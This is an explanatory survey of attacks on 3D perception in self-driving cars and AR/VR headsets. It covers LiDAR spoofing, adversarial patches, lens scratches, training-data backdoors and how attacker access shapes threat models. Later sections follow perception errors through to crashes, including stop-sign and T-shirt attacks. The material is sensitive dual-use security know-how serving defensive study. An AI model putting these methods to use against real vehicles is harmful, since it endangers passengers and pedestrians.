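# Security of 3D perception in autonomous driving and AR/VR: threat models and realistic attackers

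## How machines perceive 3D space, and where they can be deceived

3D perception turns a machine's sensor readings into an estimate of how far away surrounding things are, what they are, which space is free and what is moving. Driverless cars and robots need it to move without hitting anything. Augmented-reality (AR) headsets, which lay digital images over the wearer's view of the room, and virtual-reality (VR) headsets, which replace that view, need it to keep their images in the right place as the head turns. In most of these machines, neural networks trained on large collections of recorded scenes now interpret much of the sensor data.

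Security researchers study how someone could deliberately make those estimates wrong, and what the physical consequences would be. What each sensor measures determines what an outsider can interfere with.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, but it doesn't record distances. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes cameras as cheap and rich in meaningful detail, but weak in low light. "SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", the usual label for a survey in computer security.

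LiDAR fires short infrared laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections. Each reflection becomes one point with a position in space and a brightness, and together the points form a point cloud. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance and direction. It also uses the shift in frequency of the returning wave to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works well in fog and rain but resolves much less detail than a camera or LiDAR.

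Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses all three. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) explains that cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, while short-range LiDARs add accurate distances to the camera images, which matters around pedestrians and opening car doors. Radar keeps tracking distance and speed in snow. When rain or dirt obscures a camera, the other sensors compensate.

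A headset works at shorter range. Its outward-facing cameras capture the room while inertial measurement units (IMUs) record acceleration and rotation. Some headsets add a depth sensor, usually structured-light or time-of-flight. A structured-light sensor projects a known infrared pattern and calculates depth from how surfaces displace it. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return, as LiDAR does. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* that indoor depth sensors often leave gaps or false readings at windows and mirrors. The 2025 Vision Pro is among the better-equipped headsets. Apple lists six world-facing tracking cameras, four eye-tracking cameras, a LiDAR scanner, a separate depth camera and four IMUs.

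### Distance from an image and distance from an echo

In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, all light passes through one point and lands on a flat image plane. An object of real height H at distance Z then produces an image of height h, and similar triangles give h / f = H / Z, where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. Rearranged:

Z = f H / h

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high that appears 50 pixels tall is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m away.

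The image supplies only h of the three quantities on the right. The focal length is a property of the camera, and the real height is assumed from the typical height of a car. A half-size replica 0.75 m high and 15 m away also appears 50 pixels tall, as does a 3 m truck at 60 m. If the software assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels but the lens really has 1,500, the car that it places at 30 m is at 45 m. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because scenes of different sizes can produce exactly the same picture.

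Neural networks get around the ambiguity by learning which cues usually go with which distances, and these may not be the cues a person would expect. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Van Dijk and de Croon altered images and found that one network judged distance mainly from how low an object sat in the picture, and much less from its apparent size. This works well on a flat road. By the same formula, the tyres of a car 30 m away appear 50 pixels below the horizon when the camera is 1.5 m above the ground. The method stops working when the road slopes or the object is off the ground.

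Scale is still the main weakness of depth models in late 2026. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, running seven of them both with and without the camera's true parameters. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best of the 18 evaluations had a failure rate of 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only its overall scale wrong. They also compared images of the same table with and without objects on it, and 10 of the 11 models had a lower average scale error when the objects were present. The study did not involve attacks, but this comparison suggests that someone who chooses the objects in a scene has some influence over how large a model estimates the whole scene to be.

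LiDAR avoids the guesswork about size, because it measures a time. If the echo returns after time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance is

d = c t / 2

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 15 cm of distance. A car 30 m away returns its echo after 200 ns. A pulse that reaches the receiver 100 ns earlier or later than that makes the point appear 15 m too close or too far away.

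A conventional LiDAR receiver has no built-in way to distinguish its own laser's echoes from other light, so any light that arrives during its detection window looks like a legitimate echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) presents a sensor designed to address this weakness.

Some LiDAR designs are more selective about the light they respond to. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, distinguishes three ways of measuring the flight time. A direct LiDAR, the most common kind, times a single pulse, while a phase-based one compares the rhythm of a continuous beam with that of its echo. Both are sensitive to stray light. A frequency-modulated LiDAR sweeps the frequency of its laser and compares the echo with the outgoing beam, and Guo writes that background light and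 interference from other devices do not affect it. This claim concerns accidental interference, so a transmitter built to imitate the sweep might still deceive the sensor. Khan and colleagues' survey already lists automotive radars, which use the same principle with radio waves, among the targets of attacks. According to Nonaka and colleagues, cost limits the use of frequency-modulated LiDAR in cars.

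### Four perception tasks

A planner cannot do much with raw pixels and echoes, so perception software converts them into something more structured.

Monocular depth estimation takes one colour image and outputs a distance for every pixel. Liu and colleagues distinguish metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown positive scale α and sometimes an unknown offset β, so that if D is a valid answer, αD + β is too. Relative depth is enough to blur the background of a portrait, but a car needs metric depth to stop in time.

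3D object detection takes a point cloud, camera images or both, and outputs a list of objects. Each has a class, such as "pedestrian", a box with a position, size and heading, and normally a confidence score. The software discards low-scoring entries, so an object can disappear from the list even though the sensor measured it accurately. The box also describes an object's shape only crudely. *Scene as Occupancy* (Sima, Tong et al., 2023) gives the example of a construction vehicle whose box covers the body but leaves out the crane arm.

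Semantic scene completion handles irregular shapes by dividing space into small cubes and predicting whether each one is filled and with what. In driving, this task is called occupancy prediction, and the cubes are typically a quarter to half a metre across. The input is again images, a point cloud or both. For their benchmark, Sima and colleagues labelled over 1.4 billion cubes in 34,149 frames, with 16 classes for objects and background. They built the labels by merging LiDAR scans from different moments, which fills in much of what a single scan misses. A car on the road has no future scans to merge, so to predict what is behind a parked van, the network relies on what it learned in training about what tends to be behind vans and, at best, some earlier frames.

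Optical flow takes two consecutive video frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved across and up or down, measured in pixels. Converting that movement to a speed requires knowing the distance to the object, but the rate at which an object grows in the image gives the time to collision without it. If a car 30 m ahead is getting closer at 10 m/s, a collision is three seconds away. After a tenth of a second, the car is 29 m away and its image has grown from 50 pixels to just under 52. If the flow estimate misses half a pixel of that growth, the estimated time to collision becomes about four seconds instead of three. Khan and colleagues note that some drones navigate purely by optical flow.

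### From a measurement to a movement

Other modules must act on these outputs before anything moves. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and describes a chain of modules that all three share. In a car, the chain runs as follows.

The LiDAR receives echoes from the vehicle 30 m ahead, and perception groups them into a box. If the car has several sensors, sensor fusion combines their data before detection or matches their separate detections afterwards. Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier frames to maintain the vehicle's identity and estimate its speed. Prediction extends that track over the next few seconds, planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, localisation uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and a detailed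 map to work out where the car is.

Sima and colleagues' planner flattens the occupancy grid into a top-down map of ones and zeros, samples many possible trajectories, scores each for safety, comfort and progress, and picks the best one for the current command, such as "turn left". A later step refines the chosen path. A few wrong cubes may change the choice completely if they are in the car's lane, but may have no effect on it if they are in a corner of the map.

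Khan and colleagues point to a trust assumption throughout the chain, that each module can rely on the output of the one before it. A perception error can therefore spread to later modules, but Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, since fusion and the later stages may filter the error out. Their analysis excludes end-to-end designs, in which one network goes from sensor data to driving decisions, so findings about the modular chain may not apply to cars that use them.

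*Exploring Extended Reality with ILLIXR* (Huzaifa, Desai and colleagues, 2020) describes an open research system with the equivalent steps for headsets. Pose estimation uses camera images and IMU readings to work out the position and orientation of the wearer's head. The camera-based estimate is precise but updates only as often as the camera takes a picture, so a second component adds up the IMU readings in between. Scene reconstruction merges colour and depth images into a 3D model of the room. In 2020, few headsets apart from Microsoft's HoloLens 2 did this.

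The application then renders the virtual scene for the estimated pose. The head moves during rendering, so a final step called reprojection shifts the image to fit the newest pose. Huzaifa and colleagues put the acceptable delay between a head movement and the updated picture at under 20 milliseconds for VR, and ideally under 5 for AR, which leaves little time to check whether a reading is plausible.

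With a headset, the wearer rather than the machine acts on the pose estimate. If the estimate drifts, every virtual object drifts with it, including the virtual boundary meant to keep the wearer away from the furniture.

### Errors, adversarial examples and spoofed signals

Suppose the software places the car at 45 m when it is actually at 30 m. This error could have several causes, which need different remedies.

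A mistake in 3D perception may be an ordinary error, as when fog washes out the contrast or the model misjudges scale. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that tested driving models against 18 kinds of camera corruption, including snow, motion blur and image compression, and three kinds of LiDAR failure, such as missing points. Engineers can estimate how often such errors occur and design for that rate. But an attacker picks the place and the moment, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, explicitly leaves out flaws such as plain inaccuracy.

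Alternatively, someone may have stuck an adversarial patch on the back of the car, a pattern optimised to make the model err. This is an adversarial example, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an input modified to make a deployed model misbehave. The camera records the patch accurately, and the error occurs in the model.

Spoofing makes the measurement itself false. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines it as the injection of a deceptive physical signal, which the sensor accepts because it arrives through the same channel as the real one. As *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out, the attacker needs no contact with the sensor and does not alter its digital processing, so encrypting the data inside the car would not help. The LiDAR's ordinary protection against noise would not help either. In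 Guo's analysis, the receiver registers an echo only when the signal exceeds five times the background noise, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 3 in 10 million per comparison. This threshold works against sunlight, but an attacker's laser pulse can exceed it.

The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker can arrange spoofed points so that they also exploit a weakness in the detector. Still, the stage at which correct information is lost affects which defenses can work. Better training may help a model that misreads a patch, but it cannot recover an echo that attack pulses have replaced. Nonaka and colleagues make the same objection to software that inspects the finished point cloud, which can raise an alarm but cannot restore the real measurement.

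### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies what a system's owner wants to protect and what harm would follow if it failed. It also describes the attacker's access, knowledge and aim, and specifies which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. Without these details, "the attack succeeds" could mean that someone with the perception model's full source code changed a few pixels in a file, or that a stranger at the roadside made a car brake.

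Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. Most of the attacks described so far aim to produce wrong results, although blinding a sensor is a way to disrupt the service.

Nonaka and colleagues include a short threat model in their LiDAR paper. The table arranges it under the six parts, next to an invented headset example. The asset and the trusted parts in the LiDAR model are inferred from their design.

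| Part | Laser aimed at a car's LiDAR, after Nonaka and colleagues | Misleading picture in a headset user's room (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Correct distance measurements | Correct head pose and room model |
| Harm | A pedestrian vanishes from the point cloud and the car may not stop | The wearer walks into a table |
| Access | Outside the car; can send laser pulses into the receiver with any timing and intensity | Can hang a picture beforehand; cannot touch the headset |
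| Knowledge | May know how the defence works; cannot predict the random values it uses for each shot | Owns the same headset; has no source code |
| Aim | Corrupt the distances, for example to erase a pedestrian | Make the virtual boundary drift |
| Trusted | The LiDAR's random choices and its electronics | Motion sensors, software and network connection |

The LiDAR attacker in the table can send pulses with any timing and intensity. The defence depends on the one limit assumed for this attacker, that they cannot predict random values. Someone who catches the LiDAR's own pulses and relays them back does not need to predict anything, because the pulses already carry the right values. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relays would require additional defences, and researchers had shown relaying to be feasible well before 2020.

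## Describing the attacker: access, knowledge and aim

A threat model must specify the attacker's access, knowledge and aim separately, because one does not determine the others. *AD²* (2026), a study of networks that turn camera images straight into driving commands, assumes an attacker who cannot see inside the model, yet some of its attacks change the camera's digital images directly. An attacker with that much access might also be able to copy the model.

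### Where the attacker acts

The table orders access by how far into the machine the attacker has to reach. The people in it are plausible examples.

| Where the attacker acts | Robotaxi | Privately owned car | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and surfaces in the scene | Anyone along its service area | Anyone along the owner's usual route, or a driver nearby | Anyone who furnishes or decorates the room |
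| Light or other signals aimed at a sensor | Someone at the roadside with equipment and practice | The same | Someone in the room or with a view into it |
| Lens or sensor housing | Passengers, passers-by, cleaning staff | Anyone who walks past the parked car | Family, colleagues, earlier users of a shared device |
| Firmware, training data and supply chain | An insider at the developer or a parts supplier | The same, or a repair shop | An insider at the maker or a supplier, or a dishonest reseller |
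| Internal network and connected services | Depot staff, or an intruder in the operator's systems | A repair shop, or an intruder in the maker's online services | A malicious app, or an intruder on the home network |
| Pixels, between the camera and the model | Someone who already controls the camera or the onboard computer | The same | Someone who already controls the camera or the operating system |

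Attacks that require more access are not always harder to carry out. An attacker who can touch a lens can scratch it in seconds without electronics, while hitting a moving sensor with well-timed laser pulses takes equipment and practice.

An attacker who alters the scene does not touch the target. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns networks that map the road layout as the car drives, describes an attacker who has no live access to the car and prepares in advance from a map of the area. This attacker places objects beside the road rather than on it, where someone might notice or remove them. A robotaxi is a better target for this attacker than most private cars because it repeatedly returns to the same streets and anyone can order it to a chosen spot. It also has no driver to become suspicious, so *Attacking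 Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) does not require the attacker to hide an adversarial patch from people.

Sending signals to a sensor does not alter the vehicle's software. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard threat model for spoofing in which the attacker can change the surroundings or interfere with sensor readings, but cannot alter settings or install malware.

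An attacker needs only brief contact to tamper with a lens, and the damage then affects every scene the car enters. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a translucent film with coloured spots as one published example. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies scratches.

Supply-chain access includes access to the data on which developers train a model. An attacker who corrupts this data can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. In one lane-detection attack that Khan and colleagues survey, the trigger was traffic cones. Anyone can put out a cone, but corrupting the training data requires breaking into the developer's computers or getting help from an employee, according to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani,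 Kim and colleagues, 2025).

Robotaxis also depend on outside services that a private car may not use. Shen and colleagues identify two channels that researchers had not yet studied in this context. One updates the car's detailed map, as when a Waymo car finds roadworks and shares the change with the rest of the fleet. The other lets a remote operator take over a stuck vehicle. An intruder in either channel could influence a car's driving without deceiving any sensor.

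### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A grey-box attacker has some of this information, and a black-box attacker has none and can only observe the system's behavior.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues apply these terms separately to the model and to the vehicle around it. The usual attacker in their survey has white-box knowledge of one neural network and black-box knowledge of everything else. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* gives an example in which the attacker learns that a car uses an open-source model and downloads its weights, but does not know the other sensors' readings, which driving rules the software applies or how the controller steers.

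That is plausible for a car that runs an open-source model. *Beyond Crash* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker can obtain the weights once they know the car's make and model. This is a strong assumption for a commercial vehicle, because an attacker can know which software a car runs without having a copy. An attacker can buy a private car or a headset and take it apart, but robotaxi operators generally don't sell their cars, so an outsider would need a leak or help from an insider.

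Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker repeatedly queries the detectors and uses the returned scores to improve a 3D object, but Shen and colleagues classify several attacks that need confidence scores as grey-box. The difference matters in practice because a person on the pavement cannot see a robotaxi's confidence scores. A threat model is clearer if it lists what the attacker has, such as weights, scores or a car of the same model, and uses the colour label only as shorthand.

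### Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker without the target's weights can still use white-box methods on a substitute, an approach researchers call transfer. The attacker downloads or trains a model that does the same job, designs the attack against it, and then tries it on the real target.

An attack built on one model often works on another, but usually less well than one built on the target itself. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that white-box methods follow the gradients of one model and concentrate on the regions that are informative for that model. The attack may therefore exploit peculiarities that the target does not share.

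*SABER* (2025) designed adversarial 3D objects against three camera-based detectors and tested each object on all three. One detector, BEVFormer, scored 0.459 on a standard measure of detection quality without an attack. An object designed against BEVFormer cut its score to 0.288 (37%), while objects designed against the other two detectors, BEVDet and BEVDet4D, cut it by only about 12%. BEVDet4D extends BEVDet, and an object designed against BEVDet4D cut BEVDet's score by 36%, nearly as much as the 41% from an object designed against BEVDet itself.

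*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports the same pattern at much larger scale, comparing 60 detectors of faked images in all 3,540 pairings of substitute and target. Attacks transferred better between models that shared training data or a backbone (the main part of the network, which extracts features). The choice of substitute mattered so much that a detector could resist attacks built on one substitute, or do well on average against many, and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. A developer who tests a car against attacks from one substitute and sees little effect has therefore learned little about what an attacker might achieve with a better one.

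On 3D data, how well attacks transfer from one model to another ranges from hardly at all to very well. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports that an older attack, built on the early point-cloud network PointNet, succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against six newer models under the tighter of two limits on how much the attack could change the input. Those models classify single objects and are not driving systems, and the paper's newer method, designed for transfer, did much better. For LiDAR detectors, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) finds that the models that were easier to attack were also better substitutes for the target model when building an attack.

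*Agent-OBJ* has some of the highest rates. It measures joint success against a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR fusion detector. When the researchers replaced the camera detector with one they had not used in designing the object, joint success was 53.7%, and with a new fusion detector it was 66.2%. On KITTI, a set of recorded drives with a different sensor arrangement, it was 58.9%. But the researchers had designed the object using scores from two working detectors, so these figures do not describe an attacker who starts without such access.

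Transfer can also change what an attack does. The scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* were optimised to shift the output of depth models. They also shifted the output of depth models they were not designed for, by 19.1% in one pairing and 23.7% in another. When the researchers applied scratches designed for depth models to 3D object detectors, the detectors missed between 13% and 52% of the targets. In some of these cases, the estimated distances of the targets they still detected hardly changed.

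### What the attacker wants

Suppose again that a car is following another vehicle 30 m ahead. An injection attack makes the system perceive something that isn't there, such as a second vehicle in the gap. A removal attack hides the real vehicle. Khan and colleagues call the first an appearing attack and the second a hiding attack.

In a displacement attack, the victim's software still detects the vehicle but puts it in the wrong place. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker attaches a fixed pattern to their own car. The pattern shifts the 3D box that the victim's software draws around the car, so the car seems to be cutting into the victim's lane and the victim brakes. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector or to a good substitute for it, but no knowledge of the tracking, prediction or planning software.

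A delay attack can do harm even if the perception system's final output is correct. At 20 m/s, a car travels another 10 m before it reacts if processing takes an extra half second. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe one such attack, SlowTrack, which fills the perception system with fake bounding boxes so that detection and tracking take longer. It made vehicles crash with a success rate of 95%.

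Denial of service leaves a sensor or module with no usable output, for example by blinding a sensor with a bright light. Xu and colleagues excluded jamming from their survey of spoofing because it is easy to detect and gives the attacker less control, since it blocks readings instead of replacing them. Jamming may still harm a robotaxi company even when it is detected, because if the car's safe response is to stop, an attacker who wanted to strand it has succeeded. Shen and colleagues treat stranding as a goal in its own right and note that attackers could also achieve it with a fake obstacle or a traffic light that the car always perceives as red.

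A more specific aim usually requires more knowledge. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish attacks designed to produce a particular failure, such as steering out of the lane, from attacks that cause any perception error without controlling what follows. The first kind is more effective, but it requires an understanding of the whole system that outsiders often lack.

### The roadside attacker and the intruder

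Most of the attackers described so far are outside the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken in and knows the perception model completely, including how its developers trained it. The attacker can read and change traffic on the vehicle's network, alter data on its way from the camera to the motors, and delay or drop frames. They cannot modify the hardware, and they have to generate attacks in real time on ordinary computers. Very large deviations could also prompt an operator to step in, and the physics of the car and its sensors limits what any attack can achieve. The experiments measure the damage after a break-in, but not how likely a break-in is.

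The experiments used small research cars that had one camera and drove at 1 to 2 m/s. A neural network used the camera images to predict a point to steer towards. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The table gives the average difference between the steering value under attack and its normal average.

| Attack | Point of attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
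|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.02 | |
| Replace the model's output | Between model and controller | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Alter pixels in ten small steps | Just before the model | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Alter pixels in one step | Just before the model | 0.27 | 21.1% |
| Project false lane lines onto the road | Outside the car | 0.27 | None |
| Delay the frames | Between camera and model | 0.07 | 75.4% |

Replacing the output had the largest average effect and required no knowledge of the neural network. But its results varied so much between runs that its 95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 1.22, contains the entire interval for the ten-step pixel attack. The projector attack required no break-in and did about as well as the one-step pixel attack. Because the ten-step attack ran on the car's own computer, it increased processing time by 3,360%, which a basic performance monitor could have detected.

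The cars were slow and had no second sensor or defences, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions. The results indicate only that, on this platform, an intruder had simpler options than adversarial pixels.

### What pixel-level attacks measure

Many adversarial examples exist only as altered image files. To use one against a real car, an attacker has to change the data passing from the camera to the model, and someone with that much access can often change the steering or braking commands too.

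An attacker outside the car cannot set individual pixels. They must find an object, a print or a light that produces the right pixels through a real lens, from changing distances and angles. Shen and colleagues excluded papers that assumed digital changes without explaining how anyone could make them on a real vehicle. A pixel-level attack shows how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit that sensitivity.

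*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a threat model in which the attacker intercepts camera data before it reaches the operating system. A tampered camera module would give an attacker that access but not control of the brakes, so altering pixels may be the attacker's best option.

The main argument for pixel-level tests is that they bound the worst case. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, uses white-box attacks for this purpose and then tests separately whether they transfer to unknown systems. The reasoning is easy to state. Let B be the set of all images that an attacker could make by changing each pixel by at most ε, and let P be the images that some physical attack could produce. If P lies entirely inside B, then

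largest error over P ≤ largest error over B

A model that withstands every change in B therefore also withstands the physical attack, and nobody has to guess how a future attacker will make the changes.

The bound excludes many physical attacks, because patches and bright lights change a few pixels by far more than ε and so lie outside B. Its right-hand side is also hard to determine, because a test finds only the errors that its search method reaches. Certified robustness replaces the search with a mathematical proof, but in 2022 Shen and colleagues found that existing proofs covered only small digital changes and that extending them to physical and sensor attacks was an open problem. A pixel-level test can therefore reveal a real weakness that an attacker may not be able to exploit, and it can miss a vulnerability to physical attacks such as stickers.

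### What researchers have assumed

Shen and colleagues surveyed attacks that nearly all date from 2017 to 2021. The attacker had white-box knowledge in 66.7% of them, grey-box in 24.1% and black-box in 9.3%. Only 11.1% required access to the vehicle's software or its development. None aimed to delay a component or make it unavailable.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers from 2017 to January 2024 and kept only those in which an attack on a neural network made a whole vehicle misbehave. This left 21 of an initial 9,748 papers, 18 about cars and three about drones. They sorted the papers by 12 properties, including the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Twelve papers have an outside attacker, six have an inside attacker who changes the model's input, and three have an inside attacker who corrupts training. One paper appears in both inside groups, and one appears in none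 of the three. Only four papers describe attacks that work without white-box knowledge of the model, and almost every attack on a system with sensor fusion depends on that knowledge.

Many papers did not state their threat model, so the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the attack. They initially disagreed most about attacker knowledge. They concluded that attacks needing white-box access are less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. They also concluded that keeping the rest of the vehicle's design secret offers little protection, because hardly any attack required knowledge of it.

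The most recent of the three surveys, by Khan and colleagues, covers 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 17 cover attacks on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, seven on radar and seven on sensor fusion. The survey sorts the studies into 20 attack methods, which differ in the medium the attacker uses, the module they target or the physical principle they exploit, and one study can count towards several methods. The methods fall into six classes: adversarial patterns, specially designed objects, ordinary objects, corrupted training data, denial of service and signal spoofing. Three of the studies involve denial of service, the kind of aim that Shen and colleagues had found missing.

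In 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker interferes with the sensors' input. Khan and colleagues also conclude that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar attacks assume white-box knowledge. Their own list contains exceptions, such as a radar attack with "black-box" in its title and a study of black-box attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion.

Khan and colleagues count only 15 of 48 studies that include real-world tests, and fewer still that cover varied weather and light. They attribute this partly to cost, since such tests need a closed track, safety drivers and an instrumented car. Their own demonstration was not a real-world test either. The attacker in their threat model stands 10 to 100 m from the car and deceives its camera and LiDAR together, but in the experiment they pasted a picture of a pedestrian and a matching cluster of points into recorded data. The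 detector accepted the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. They acknowledge that this tests what happens if both signals arrive as intended, not whether anyone could deliver them.

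## Tracing a perception error to a crash or a needless stop

Khan and colleagues' experiment ended once the false pedestrian appeared in the detector's output, so it did not show whether a car would have braked. Component-level success is the share of frames or trials in which one model gives the wrong output. A system-level effect is a wrong physical action by the whole vehicle, such as a collision or needless hard braking. To decide whether a wrong output matters, an analyst has to follow it through tracking, prediction and planning, and check whether it persists until the car has to act.

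### From a wrong box to the brakes

To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car must start braking while it still has room to stop. At speed v and constant deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a. For hard braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h, that is about 20 m, plus 1.7 m for every tenth of a second the software takes to react. If the car first detects the obstacle at 10 m, it hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h, however well perception works from then on. To cause a collision, an attacker must therefore keep the obstacle hidden until the car is within 20 m of it. Causing a needless stop requires keeping a false obstacle in place while the car brakes. Two seconds of braking at 6 m/s² reduces the car's speed by 43 km/h.

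The number of bad frames needed to cause a crash or a needless stop depends on the tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes two thresholds that most trackers use. A tracker starts a new track only after the detector has reported an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track only after R consecutive frames without a matching detection. The paper takes H = 6 and R = 60 from earlier work, for a camera recording 30 frames a second. With those settings, an attacker would have to suppress 60 detections in a row to erase a car that the software is already tracking. If frames are independent, an attack with a 98% chance of success per frame has only a 30% chance of doing this.

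An attacker can fool a tracker in fewer frames by moving a detection than by erasing it. A tracker uses an object's estimated velocity to predict where it will be in the next frame, and matches a box near that position to the same object. If an attack shifts the box slightly, the track acquires a false sideways velocity and can drift away from the real car. In 20 clips of recorded driving, Jia and colleagues needed to alter two to three frames on average. With three frames, their attack succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased detections succeeded at most 25% of the time. Because trackers keep unmatched tracks to tolerate missed detections, the false track can then survive for up to R frames, and the real car has no track until H frames have passed.

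Prediction can enlarge the error further. If the estimated sideways velocity is wrong by 1 m/s, the predicted position is wrong by 3 m after three seconds, which is most of a lane's width. But driving software contains simple safeguards that research prototypes often leave out. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths an object's path before predicting its future and may skip the prediction if the object is hardly moving. One published attack makes a predictor forecast that a parked car will pull out, but according to the survey, Apollo would not make a prediction for the parked car.

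### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

Until 2023, papers on hiding stop signs and pedestrians from detectors reported success frame by frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to measure how such attacks affect a complete driving system. They printed stop signs carrying three published attacks, filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, and ran four detectors on the video to get a detection rate for each stretch of the approach. They then simulated a car with tracking, planning and control software driving towards a stop sign, and randomly dropped its detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

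The best combination of attack and detector reached a component-level success rate of 71.2%, and the average over all five was about 45%. Yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per setting. With only ten runs, the true violation rate in a single setting could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), but the result was the same in every setting.

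The attacks failed because the car was already tracking the sign when it came within braking distance, about 15 m at 30 mph. The table gives the share of frames in which two of the detectors found the sign.

| Distance to the sign | YOLOv2, normal sign | YOLOv2, attacked sign | YOLOv3, normal sign | YOLOv3, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
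| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0–11.8% | 0% |

The YOLOv2 columns also show where the 71.2% comes from. It is the average miss rate over nine stretches of road, five of which lie beyond 20 m, where the detector never found the normal sign either. The normal sign's miss rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. A component-level figure is of little use without the figure for the same scene with no attack.

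Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system, concentrating on the critical distances, from the farthest point at which the detector normally sees the sign to the point at which the car must start braking. The new attacks caused violations in about 70% of runs on average, excluding settings in which the car also failed to stop for a normal sign. Rates in individual settings ranged from 10% to 100%. In one intermediate version of the YOLOv2 attack, component-level success rose only from 71.2% to 74.2% overall, but it rose from 33.1% to 54.7% within the critical distances, and violations at 25 mph went from 0% to 90%.

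The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. In a further test at 35 mph, the researchers varied the tracker and the braking of a car with a YOLOv5 detector. At 6.0 m/s², the original attack still caused no violations. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. The car needs 36 m to stop with gentle braking instead of 20 m, and at 36 m the attack hid the sign in every frame. Apollo's tracker also deletes a track after only six missed frames and Autoware's after five, compared with 60 in Jia and colleagues' analysis.

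One existing attack designed for a single component, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, still caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian wearing it in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned pattern did so in 82%.

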